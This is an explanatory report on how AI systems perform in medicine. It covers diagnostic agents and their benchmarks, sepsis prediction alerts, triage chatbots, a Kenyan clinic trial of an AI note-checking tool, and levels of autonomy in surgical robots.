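MIRA reached the recorded diagnosis in 88.9% of cases. On 311 of those cases, it was right 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for four experienced specialists and 71.1% for a mixed group of specialists and residents. The doctors worked under the same constraints as MIRA. The Decoder reports that MIRA's accuracy ranged from 98.6% for appendicitis to 72.4% for pneumonia. Appendicitis and cholecystitis made up almost half of the cases, so its average accuracy would probably be lower in a department that saw more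 chest infections.

The cardiologist Eric Topol reports in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine* that MIRA also did better at treatment, correctly ordering 53.5% of procedures, compared with 38.3% for the specialists. Reviewers judged 99.8% of its 468 drug orders correct and safe. It missed no patient who needed admission, but it also admitted more patients than the physicians did, which makes such misses less likely.

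MIRA's largest lead was in listing the medicines patients already took at home. It recorded 95% of them, while the specialists recorded 12.5%, even with credit for entries like "continue home medications". Kather and colleagues don't take this as evidence of better medicine, because emergency doctors often leave the full list until they have dealt with more urgent things. The doctors in the mixed group prescribed duplicate drugs less often than MIRA did (0.7% of drugs against 4.6%).

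Newer models have raised the diagnostic scores a little. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran an adapted MIRA on 546 emergency admissions with twelve conditions. Its accuracy was 86.1% and 89.9% with two of the models and 91.7% with the best, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Four physicians had correctly diagnosed 77.6% of a sample of 290 admissions from an overlapping set. But Claude Sonnet 5 recognised only 53% of the 21 pneumonias and 40% of the seven cases of bleeding around the brain. It recognised 86% of the heart attacks, though there were only 13.

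Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator also chooses its questions and tests one at a time, by simulating a panel of physicians who discuss what to do next. Bao and colleagues note that it was more accurate than generalist physicians on both published case records and emergency records. The physicians in its 56-case comparison had to work without reference books or colleagues, so the result overstates the advantage it would have over a doctor in an ordinary hospital.

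### Treatment over several visits

Google's AMIE, described in *Nature* alongside MIRA, also plans care after the diagnosis. One of its two agents chats with the patient. The other works more slowly in the background, reading clinical guidelines, drafting four treatment plans and combining them into one. Topol says this takes about 80 seconds.

Google compared its AI system AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 cases. Actors played the patients by text chat, over three visits about two days apart, and 30 physicians rated the resulting plans. At the first visit, the raters judged the overall plan appropriate in 95% of cases for AMIE and 72% for the primary care physicians. By the third, the figures were 98% and 81%. AMIE's treatments were precise enough in 95% of cases, compared with 67% for the primary care physicians, and followed guidelines in 100%, compared with 86%. The study's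 main conclusion was only that AMIE's management was at least as good as the primary care physicians'.

In Topol's example of this precision, a physician might write that the patient should have an antibiotic, whereas AMIE named amoxicillin, gave the dose and duration, and added a reminder to check for a penicillin allergy. AMIE's version is more useful to a pharmacist, but both may reflect the same decision, and a physician in a clinic would have to fill in the details before anyone could dispense the drug. Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics quoted by The Decoder, thought many of AMIE's advantages lay in the precision and completeness of its plans rather than in clear differences in clinical correctness.

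Following guidelines closely isn't always good. Topol points out that guidelines suit most patients but don't account for a particular patient's fears, past experiences or ability to pay, and that many are based more on expert opinion than on evidence.

Google also tested how much AMIE's elaborate design contributed to the result. The design helped a great deal with the older Gemini 1.5 Flash model, but the benefit almost disappeared with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A general-purpose model might do nearly as well today without the second agent. On a separate test of drug knowledge, AMIE beat the physicians 58% to 48% on the harder questions, even though the physicians could look things up. Neither AMIE nor the physicians reached 75% even on the easier questions, a poor score for prescribing unsupervised.

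### What earns the points

AMIE's detailed prescriptions and MIRA's drug lists both scored well partly because they were complete. Completeness also affects the most quoted result from Brodeur and colleagues, the 89% against 34% on the management vignettes. As allenlimd explains, the question about weight loss has 19 points spread over 22 items. A scan of the abdomen earns one point, as does asking whether the patient has enough to eat, and nobody loses points for ordering too much. So a model that lists everything will outscore a physician who names only the four tests she would order.

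The journal cases had a similar problem. One patient turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. The model proposed more than 30 tests, including a painful bone marrow biopsy, and the graders still marked its plan as "helpful". In a hospital, staff would have to perform those tests and follow up on the false alarms.

This criticism is fair, but it can't explain the whole gap. GPT-4 also writes long answers, and it scored only 42% on the same vignettes, close to the physicians, so the later model must have included more of the right items. allenlimd is also wrong to say that the earlier physicians answered different cases. They answered the same ones under a different group of researchers.

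The emergency experiment largely avoids the problem, because nobody could list more than five diagnoses. MIRA's developers counted superfluous tests as well as missed ones. MIRA ordered about half of the blood tests the original hospital had done, compared with 28% for the specialists, but it requested fewer scans than the specialists did. Extra blood tests are usually cheap and do little harm, so this seems a reasonable trade-off. Kather and colleagues cite evidence that Microsoft's system can save money without losing much accuracy when one of its simulated physicians tracks costs.

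Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, trained an LLM called PrecepTron to mark answers as the physicians in earlier studies had. When PrecepTron re-marked the emergency lists, o1 was "on par with" the internists at every stage, a weaker result than the one in *Science*. This is not an independent check, because PrecepTron was trained on the original graders' scores and would copy their biases, and several of the same researchers worked on both papers.

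PrecepTron made another experiment practical, in which Buckley and colleagues showed GPT-5 only the first few words of a case, asked for a diagnosis, then added a few more words and asked again. The 50 journal cases they used dated from 2025 onwards, too recent for GPT-5 to have seen in training. A typical case is about 1,080 words long. Given roughly the first 40 words, GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis in a list of ten for 42% of the cases, but ranked it first for only 12%.

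In one case, GPT-5 was given only the words "A 19-year-old woman was admitted to this" and correctly suggested a rare brain inflammation that can accompany an ovarian tumour. Nothing in those words indicates a brain disease. The guess was probably right because medical journals often publish cases of this disease in young women. Most 19-year-old women who come to an emergency department have something much more common, so a model that guessed this way there would often be wrong.

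GPT-5 needed even less text for the management vignettes. On four of five questions, it earned at least 80% of the available points after reading about 40 words or fewer, and on three of those after about eight. Often the question itself contained the important facts. For example, a model that reads only that a woman has cirrhosis, and is then asked whether to drain the fluid from her abdomen, can recite the standard advice.

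A model could also score highly without making the right diagnosis. One diagnostic vignette describes a man who has had little stamina since his wife died. From the opening lines, GPT-5 suggested depression, a hidden cancer (most likely of the bowel) or heart failure. The man had multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, but GPT-5 still scored at least 80%.

### Does the machine change its mind?

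A physician's first impression is often wrong, so a good diagnostician revises it as results come in. Evaluations that show the whole case at once and grade only the final answer don't measure this skill well. According to M3 Global Research's summary of what appears to be *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao et al., 2026, *JAMA Network Open*), models settle on a diagnosis too early when several remain possible, and they are not ready to make decisions alone.

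Bao and colleagues provide some evidence in the other direction. Instead of writing out its reasoning, their own agent, Decision2Care, gives a probability for every option on a list at each step, so a reviewer can watch the probabilities change. One patient, whose gallbladder had been removed, had pain in the upper right abdomen. From the history alone, the agent still gave an inflamed gallbladder a probability of 89% and a clot in the lungs 5%. The probability of a clot, which was the correct diagnosis, rose to 45% after a scan of the abdomen and 96% after a scan of the chest.

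Few medical students would make the agent's initial mistake in this case, but the agent recovered from it. Across all 546 admissions, the true disease was first on the agent's list in 71% of runs based on the history alone and in 93% after the tests. But the list contained only the twelve conditions in the study and "none of these". This makes revising a diagnosis much easier than when the right disease may not have occurred to anybody. When the agent had to choose its final diagnosis from the full range of standard diagnostic codes, it was right 86.5% of the time.

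### Are these systems better than doctors?

The strongest objection to that conclusion is that all of these systems worked from text and never examined a patient. A physician can see that a man with chest pain is grey and sweating, but MIRA would have this information only if a clinician had written it down. The second-stage records that o1 received in Boston already contained the emergency physician's reasoning about the patient, which may explain some of its improvement. The physicians in the comparison also had only text, which was fair to o1 but removed the part of the work that human doctors are best placed to do. Brodeur and colleagues accept this limit, and they cite a 2025 test of OpenAI's later model o3 on 377 published cases as evidence that models reason less well from images than from words. They also cite it as a reason to expect newer models to match or exceed o1 on written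 cases.

MIRA meets part of the objection because it had to decide what to ask and which tests to order. But it could get results only for tests that the original doctors had ordered. If a scan it requested was unavailable, that also hinted that those doctors had not suspected anything the scan would show. Its patient was an LLM that answered politely and from a written history. Kather and colleagues checked whether these conversations were too easy and found that generally less than half of what the simulated patients said was relevant to the diagnosis, but they acknowledge that real emergency patients may be less orderly. Human actors played AMIE's patients, but they typed their answers.

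The choice of patients is a problem too. The Boston cases were a random sample, but only of patients admitted to a medical ward or intensive care. MIRA's patients all had one of eight conditions, and the developers removed a few whose records lacked essential evidence. Neither study included people whom doctors had examined and sent home, so the results provide little evidence of how often these systems would diagnose a serious disease in someone who doesn't have one. Both sets of records also came from Beth Israel Deaconess, so the findings may not apply to a hospital with different patients or a different way of writing notes.

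Memorisation is less of a worry for o1 than for MIRA. o1's accuracy was 79.8% on journal cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% on those published afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. The six diagnostic vignettes had never been public, and the emergency records were private. MIRA's cases, however, came from a database that researchers can download. If the underlying models had trained on it, MIRA's real accuracy would be lower than reported.

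Some studies allowed the physicians outside help. The doctors who scored 34% on the management vignettes and 74% on the diagnostic ones could consult reference works and search the internet, but they could not call a specialist, as a hospital doctor would with a hard case. MIRA's physicians came from the German emergency system and worked on American records through a simulated patient, which may have reduced their accuracy somewhat.

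These studies are strong evidence that finding the right diagnosis in a written record does not require a human. The models matched or beat the physicians in every main comparison of diagnostic accuracy, with ties on the diagnoses too dangerous to miss, the unpublished vignettes and the full records at admission. But the studies do not show that a hospital could entrust its patients to these systems, because emergency decisions, as Brodeur and colleagues say, are often less about the exact diagnosis than about who needs care first, what to do immediately, and whether the patient can go home.

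A hospital might instead hand over to an AI system only the cases in which the system is very confident. In the half of admissions where Bao and colleagues' agent was most confident, it was right 98.5% of the time. It was confident but wrong in four cases, and the researchers traced each error to a single imaging report.

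## How does AI perform with real patients and in emergencies?

In the Boston experiment, o1 worked from the records of 76 past emergency patients, and MIRA's simulated patients never got worse during the text conversation. Staff in a working emergency department have to act before they know much. A patient with chest pain may arrive with no records and too little breath to answer questions. Doctors and nurses have to see, hear or feel some of the most useful signs, such as grey skin, a weak pulse or a rigid abdomen. They also have to keep reassessing the patient because his condition changes, and an ECG that was normal at first may show a blocked artery half an hour later.

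Delay can do as much harm as a wrong answer. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in treating it with a 4% increase in mortality. Some mistakes also do much more harm than others. Rating a harmless pain as urgent makes other people wait longer, but that is usually far less serious than missing a heart attack.

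### Sepsis alerts

Detecting sepsis is the best-studied use of AI for emergencies inside hospitals. The early signs of sepsis, such as fever, a fast pulse and confusion, have many other causes, and staff can easily miss them on a busy ward. A program can recalculate every patient's risk from the electronic record several times an hour, which no nurse could do.

Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a weighted sum of facts from the record, much like the formulas Meehl studied. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, meaning it had a 63% chance of scoring a random patient with sepsis higher than a random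 patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Epic had reported much better results. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan, quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes to identify sepsis, which he considered too imprecise to matter to hospitals or patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study from two Houston emergency departments, cites research on admitted patients that found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. At those rates, if 70 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis, the model would catch about 23 of them and raise about 170 false alarms. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites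 areas under the curve from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

A rival system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), had more encouraging results in 2022. It monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals (Physician's Weekly, 2022). The analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients did better if a clinician confirmed the alert. Among those the system also rated as high risk, mortality was 4.5 percentage points lower for patients with a confirmed alert than for those without one, after statistical adjustment (Medical Xpress, 2022).

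A difference that large would save many lives if the alert caused it, but the study doesn't establish that it did. TREWS had flagged all 6,877 patients, so the study compared ways of responding to an alert, not hospitals with and without one. The responses also weren't assigned at random. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts more readily on quieter shifts or when the sepsis was more obvious, and statistical adjustment can't fully remove such differences. Several authors had financial ties to Bayesian Health, the company developing TREWS. Scientific American reported that the company's founder, Suchi Saria, helped lead the evaluation.

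Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. The new version combines many small decision trees instead of using one weighted sum, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, although more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed the new version through 227,091 hospital visits and stays in four US health systems. They set the cut-off in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

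| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, in correctly flagged cases | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out because they began in the first hour, before a blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

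The new version is clearly better than the original, which had a positive predictive value of 7% to 14% in the same four systems. It also gives an hour or more of warning, which is long enough to start treatment. MetroHealth had the highest area under the curve but not the highest positive predictive value, because sepsis was rarer there than in Oregon. The model did worst at the two specialist centres, whose patients tended to have more complicated illnesses.

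The last row of the table shows a serious limitation for emergency care. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. These patients probably include some of the sickest arrivals, and staff would have to recognise them without the model's help.

The study may also slightly overstate the model's accuracy. It counted a case as sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so an alert that prompted staff to do these things could be counted as correct partly for that reason. Sepsis rates didn't change after the hospitals introduced the new version, which suggests that this rarely happened. If the model missed a case and nobody treated it, the study could not count it as a miss. Wong and colleagues did not design the study to measure the effect on deaths,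 so it is unclear whether the better accuracy saved lives.

### What false alarms do to staff

Suppose that 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have sepsis, and that an alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The alert catches 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. Staff receive 135 alerts, about 30% of which are correct. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, staff spend almost 16 hours on the false alarms.

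Most hospitals would accept that burden if it saved even one life. The greater danger is alert fatigue, in which staff who have answered many false alarms begin to respond slowly or dismiss alerts without looking. If nurses in the example came to ignore half of all alerts, the hospital would act on alerts for only 20 of its 50 septic patients. The alert's measured sensitivity would still be 80%, but its effective sensitivity would be 40%.

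Real sepsis alerts can tire staff more than the one in this example. Epic's new version recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so the same patient can cross the cut-off repeatedly. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis beginning within the next 12 hours. A hospital can suppress repeat alerts for eight hours, which greatly reduces the number but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. It can also raise the cut-off. If that changed the example's sensitivity to 60% and specificity to 97%, the alert would raise only about 29 false alarms but would miss 20 septic patients instead of 10.

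A machine that acted on its own alerts wouldn't tire, but in the original example it would give antibiotics to 95 people without sepsis, exposing them to side effects and perhaps delaying treatment for their actual condition. An alert can be accurate enough to justify sending a nurse to the bedside but far too inaccurate to start treatment automatically.

### Chatbots that tell people how urgent their symptoms are

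Many emergencies begin at home, where there is no nurse. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on health, including how urgently to see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) at the Mount Sinai health system in New York soon tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 vignettes and ran each in 16 variants, changing details such as the patient's race and sex or whether a friend had played down the symptoms. Three physicians had decided the right level of urgency, and for half of the vignettes only one level was acceptable.

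| Correct advice | Number of answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of its 64 answers about emergencies (52%), advising them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The 64 answers came from four vignettes about two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health correctly identified rising carbon dioxide as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but then cited his ability to speak in full sentences. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta),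 none of its 128 answers under-triaged the patient. It seems to recognise obvious emergencies more reliably than ones that are still developing.

The advice was also more likely to shift when a friend or relative played down the symptoms. Among the vignettes with two acceptable levels, this raised the share of shifted answers from 3.3% to 13.3%, but nearly all the shifted answers were still acceptable.

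ChatGPT Health has a banner that links suicidal patients to a US crisis line, but it appeared inconsistently. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the vignette contained only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also contained normal test results, even though these did not change his risk.

### Is the 52% figure fair?

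The test required a single letter from A to D and forbade clarifying questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues argued that this format affects the score. They ran the 60 vignettes, without the variants, on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in Australia, where they work.

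With the original instructions, the six models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes in 17% of their answers. When the researchers rewrote the vignettes in a patient's own words and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. It fell to 21% when the models read the same rewritten messages but had to reply with one letter.

The free-form answers scored badly partly because their advice was conditional. For the ketoacidosis vignette without test results, the models typically advised checking blood sugar and ketones immediately, seeing someone that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The two LLMs that marked the answers often scored this as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours", which counts as under-triage. A physician who reviewed a small sample rated 20 of 23 answers as safe. The physician also disagreed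 with the original study's view that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department.

The 52% comes from two conditions, one of them disputed, so it doesn't estimate how often chatbots miss emergencies in general. ChatGPT Health under-triaged only one of the four basic vignettes without variants. But the criticism doesn't show that the advice is safe. Even with the original instructions, the six models sent the asthma patient to the emergency department in only 4 of 12 answers when given no test results. Conditional advice also leaves a frightened person to take the measurement, interpret it and decide.

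Other tests have found fewer missed emergencies, but still too many to ignore. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three newer chatbots on questions about breathing problems. Among 50 high-risk answers from each, under-triage was 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 under-triaged emergencies across 15 chatbots and 112 vignettes. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 cases and in about 96% of all answers, so the ratings could not have helped a user spot the mistakes.

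Human triage is far from perfect too. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, which covered about 1,500 children, nurses' urgency ratings matched physicians' in 53% of cases, compared with 76% for ChatGPT 4o and 47% for Grok 3. These figures measure agreement with physicians, not how ill the children turned out to be. Still, the nurses' results make it hard to argue that a chatbot should be perfect before it helps with triage.

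### When a layperson has to describe the problem

The triage vignettes came with the relevant facts already chosen. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial from Oxford that tested what happens when ordinary people have to choose the facts themselves. Each of the 1,298 UK adults in the trial received up to two of ten medical scenarios. They imagined that they had the symptoms, chose one of five options from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Some could chat with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

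When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%, on average. But participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group was just as good at choosing what to do and significantly better at naming a relevant condition.

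Users probably left out important facts, which helps explain why the models' advantage disappeared. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario. The researchers read 30 of the transcripts closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. Users added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. A physician taking a history would have asked about the missing symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter.

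Many users then failed to pick the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and about a third of these were correct. The users' final lists were only slightly more accurate. In one case, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One reply correctly recommended emergency care, while the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

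Bean and colleagues also repeated the test with an LLM playing the participants. The simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, more often than the real people did, and their scores did not reliably predict which scenarios people would find hard. This is a reason for caution about MIRA, which also interviewed simulated patients.

The trial is limited in important ways because its participants weren't ill or frightened and its models date from 2024. A newer chatbot that asks better questions might lose less information. But higher exam scores alone wouldn't solve the problem, since these models could already name a relevant condition almost every time.

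Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, concludes in UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that patients should not yet use public LLMs for diagnosis or triage, and that clinicians perform better in real-world triage. The Oxford results give some support to his advice for patients, but they provide no direct evidence about clinicians because none assessed the participants in the trial. For somebody with chest pain at three in the morning, the realistic alternative to an LLM may be a search engine, and the trial found no difference between the two in how well people chose what to do.

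### AI in working clinics

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu county, trained clinicians describe patients to the AI. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. As the officers type their notes, a tool called AI Consult sends the text to GPT-4o, which comments on the diagnosis and treatment. The officers can accept or ignore the comments.

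Penda first evaluated the tool in partnership with OpenAI. In a comparison of nearly 40,000 visits, independent physicians reviewed the records and judged that officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Fewer errors don't always make patients healthier, because many infections clear up even when treated wrongly, and some patients get worse despite correct treatment.

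In a later trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. Within 14 days, treatment had failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

These raw figures slightly favour the control group, but the two groups were distributed differently across the 16 clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and only 9% of the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result is compatible with a modest benefit or none. In absolute terms, the estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients (range: 13 fewer to 1 more).

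The notes improved more clearly. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to approve of the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had used AI Consult. But the trial found no clear improvement in several specific decisions, such as whether officers used antibiotics correctly for patients with a fever or started treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure. Some of the improvement may therefore have been in what officers wrote down rather than in what they did. The software cost about four cents per patient and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower, but this leaves out the other costs of running the system.

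The officers may have ignored too much good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had given its most serious warning and rated 92% of its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officers' decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 72% of cases. The trial's results therefore reflect how busy officers used the tool, and following its advice more closely might have been more effective. But 4% of the advice was unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so always following it would also have put some patients at risk.

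Reviewers attributed no harm in the trial to AI Consult. There were 14 deaths or hospitalisations in the AI group and 17 in the control group, far too few to show whether the tool affects either. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients. The South Australian trial of an AI tool for chest pain also found clear changes in care but no clear change in patients' outcomes.

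Penda's trial also provides little evidence about the most urgent cases, because it excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment or referral. Even in less urgent cases, the software depended on somebody examining the patient. Michigan Public (2026) describes how a clinical officer named Njeri listened to an infant's heart and heard a whoosh, a sign of a possible heart defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day and credited AI Consult with helping her. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The software may well be the reason she caught the defect, but it works from typed notes and could not have heard the sound itself.

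### Which emergency tasks could a machine take over?

The best candidate for automation is monitoring patients' records for signs of deterioration. No hospital has enough nurses to recalculate every patient's risk four times an hour, and Epic's new model often gives warning before clinicians suspect anything. Software can do this without a clinician reviewing each score, as long as an alert leads to an examination and not directly to treatment. The hospital also needs to test the alert on its own patients, because accuracy varied so much between the four health systems. Checking clinicians' notes is another good candidate, since AI Consult does it cheaply and adds little time to visits.

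Triage calls for more limited autonomy. A hospital could let software move a patient up the queue but not down it. A false alarm would then waste some time, but if the software missed an emergency, the patient's priority would still depend on the nurse's judgement. The Mount Sinai results suggest that this might not overwhelm an emergency department, because ChatGPT Health told none of the patients who could stay at home to go to one. Those patients were hypothetical, however, so a hospital would need to test the rule with real ones.

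The same approach makes sense for advice to the public. There is a strong case for letting chatbots tell people to seek help immediately, but a weak one for letting them decide that it is safe to stay at home. A chatbot that tells someone with stroke symptoms to call an ambulance can save time, and an unnecessary trip to hospital is usually a tolerable mistake. Reassurance is much riskier, because a person who leaves out a symptom may receive sensible advice for a different illness, and no one will be there to notice.

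Much of the rest still requires someone to be with the patient, including taking a history from a confused or terrified person, finding a weak pulse, and giving treatment while the diagnosis is uncertain. Cameras and sensors could supply some of what a clinician notices, but text alone leaves things out, as it did with the asthma patient. His ability to speak in full sentences was reassuring when he typed his message, but a nurse beside him could have seen whether he was getting tired.

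## Can robots operate without a surgeon?

When a patient gets worse, someone may have to treat them by hand, for example by opening a blocked artery. Hospitals already use robots in a great many operations, but surgeons still do most of the operating. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) cites about 3.15 million procedures in 2025 with the da Vinci robot. A surgeon controls the da Vinci's every movement from a console, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*.

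A surgeon remotely directed every movement of the humanoid robots used in two surgeries on pigs, as Outlook Business' *Who Is 'Surgie'?* explains. ABC News' July 2026 headline, *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time*, made it sound as if the robots had operated by themselves.

### Levels of surgical autonomy

Researchers rank surgical robots by autonomy, on a scale adapted from the one used for self-driving cars. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* sets out six levels, from 0 to 5. The table's examples of robots at levels 1 to 3 come from *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which uses a similar scale.

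| Level | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Nothing by itself | Hand-held keyhole instruments |
| 1: robot assistance | Follows the surgeon's continuous control | da Vinci |
| 2: task autonomy | Performs a preset action for one task | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet, following a treatment map |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Plans for the individual patient and carries out the plan under supervision | TSolution One, which mills bone in knee and hip surgery while the surgeon watches |
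| 4: high autonomy | Plans, operates and adjusts the plan, with a surgeon overseeing | Disputed |
| 5: full autonomy | Operates without human help | None |

Lee and colleagues found 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. They put 42 at level 1 autonomy, four at level 2 and three at level 3. One of the level 3 robots positions needles for prostate biopsies, and another harvests hair follicles for transplants. At levels 2 and 3, the surgeon still reviews what the robot is about to do and decides whether it should go ahead.

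*Surgery 4.0* argues that some machines already work at level 4, including eye lasers and bone-milling robots. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and positions the eye, and the laser then reshapes the cornea in a programmed sequence. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* reserves level 4 for robots that can adjust their own plan during an operation, and gives no existing example. The two papers disagree mainly about whether a machine's level should depend on the actions it performs or the decisions it makes. An eye laser cuts by itself but makes few decisions once the surgeon has set it up, so it replaces her manual work more than her judgement.

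Bone is well suited to robotic surgery because it keeps its shape, so a plan based on a scan still fits when the cutting starts. Soft organs change shape, and the research robots described below are designed to deal with that.

### Stitching the bowel of living pigs

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), from a team led by the engineer Axel Krieger, joined the cut ends of pigs' bowels through keyhole incisions in 2022, a procedure called anastomosis. ASME's *Robot Performs Laparoscopic Surgery* reports that at least 10% of anastomoses leak because of a badly placed stitch, and patients then need further procedures.

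STAR used fluorescent markers on the bowel that showed up in near-infrared light. An endoscope (a camera on a tube) tracked the markers and measured the tissue in three dimensions. The software used this information to generate plans for where the stitches should go, and the operator chose one. The robot then carried it out with a tool that drove the needle through the tissue in a circle, keeping the needle inside the mechanism. Engineers had written the sequence of steps by hand, so STAR did not learn it from examples.

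The team operated on four pigs and followed them for a week. STAR spaced its stitches more evenly and placed the needle more consistently than expert surgeons, according to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*. But *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that only 66.28% of STAR's stitches in living animals were correct at the first attempt. About a third needed correcting, which would be hard to accept in an unsupervised robot.

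### Clipping and cutting around the gallbladder

Ji Woong Kim, Krieger and their colleagues used imitation learning to train a later system, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, to control a da Vinci robot (*SRT-H* project page, 2025). It clipped and cut the duct and artery leading to the gallbladder, but did not perform the rest of the removal.

According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from deeplearning.ai, the team trained the robot on about 17 hours of recordings of people steering it on 34 pig specimens. The recordings included the camera images and the position of each arm. The team divided them into short labelled demonstrations, about 16,000 according to the article and 18,000 according to the project page. In some, a person deliberately put the robot into a bad position, such as just missing the gallbladder, then showed it how to recover.

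Two AI models divide the work. Every three seconds, the planner takes in the five latest endoscope images and produces three outputs:

- the next task, such as "grab gallbladder"
- a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs to correct itself
- a correction, such as "move right arm to the right"

The controller receives the correction if the flag is "yes" and the task otherwise. It combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and the robot's wrist cameras to generate roughly the next two seconds of movement. In one operation, the clip applier approached both tubes at once, and a correction from the planner redirected it to one.

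The ability to recover from mistakes matters because an operation has many steps. If each of 17 steps worked 97% of the time and any failure ended the operation, only about 60% of operations would succeed. SRT-H completed all 17 steps on all eight specimens in its test, correcting itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science. SRT-H's planner chose the right next task 97% of the time and the right correction 70% of the time. A poor correction need not end the operation, since the planner can issue another one three seconds later.

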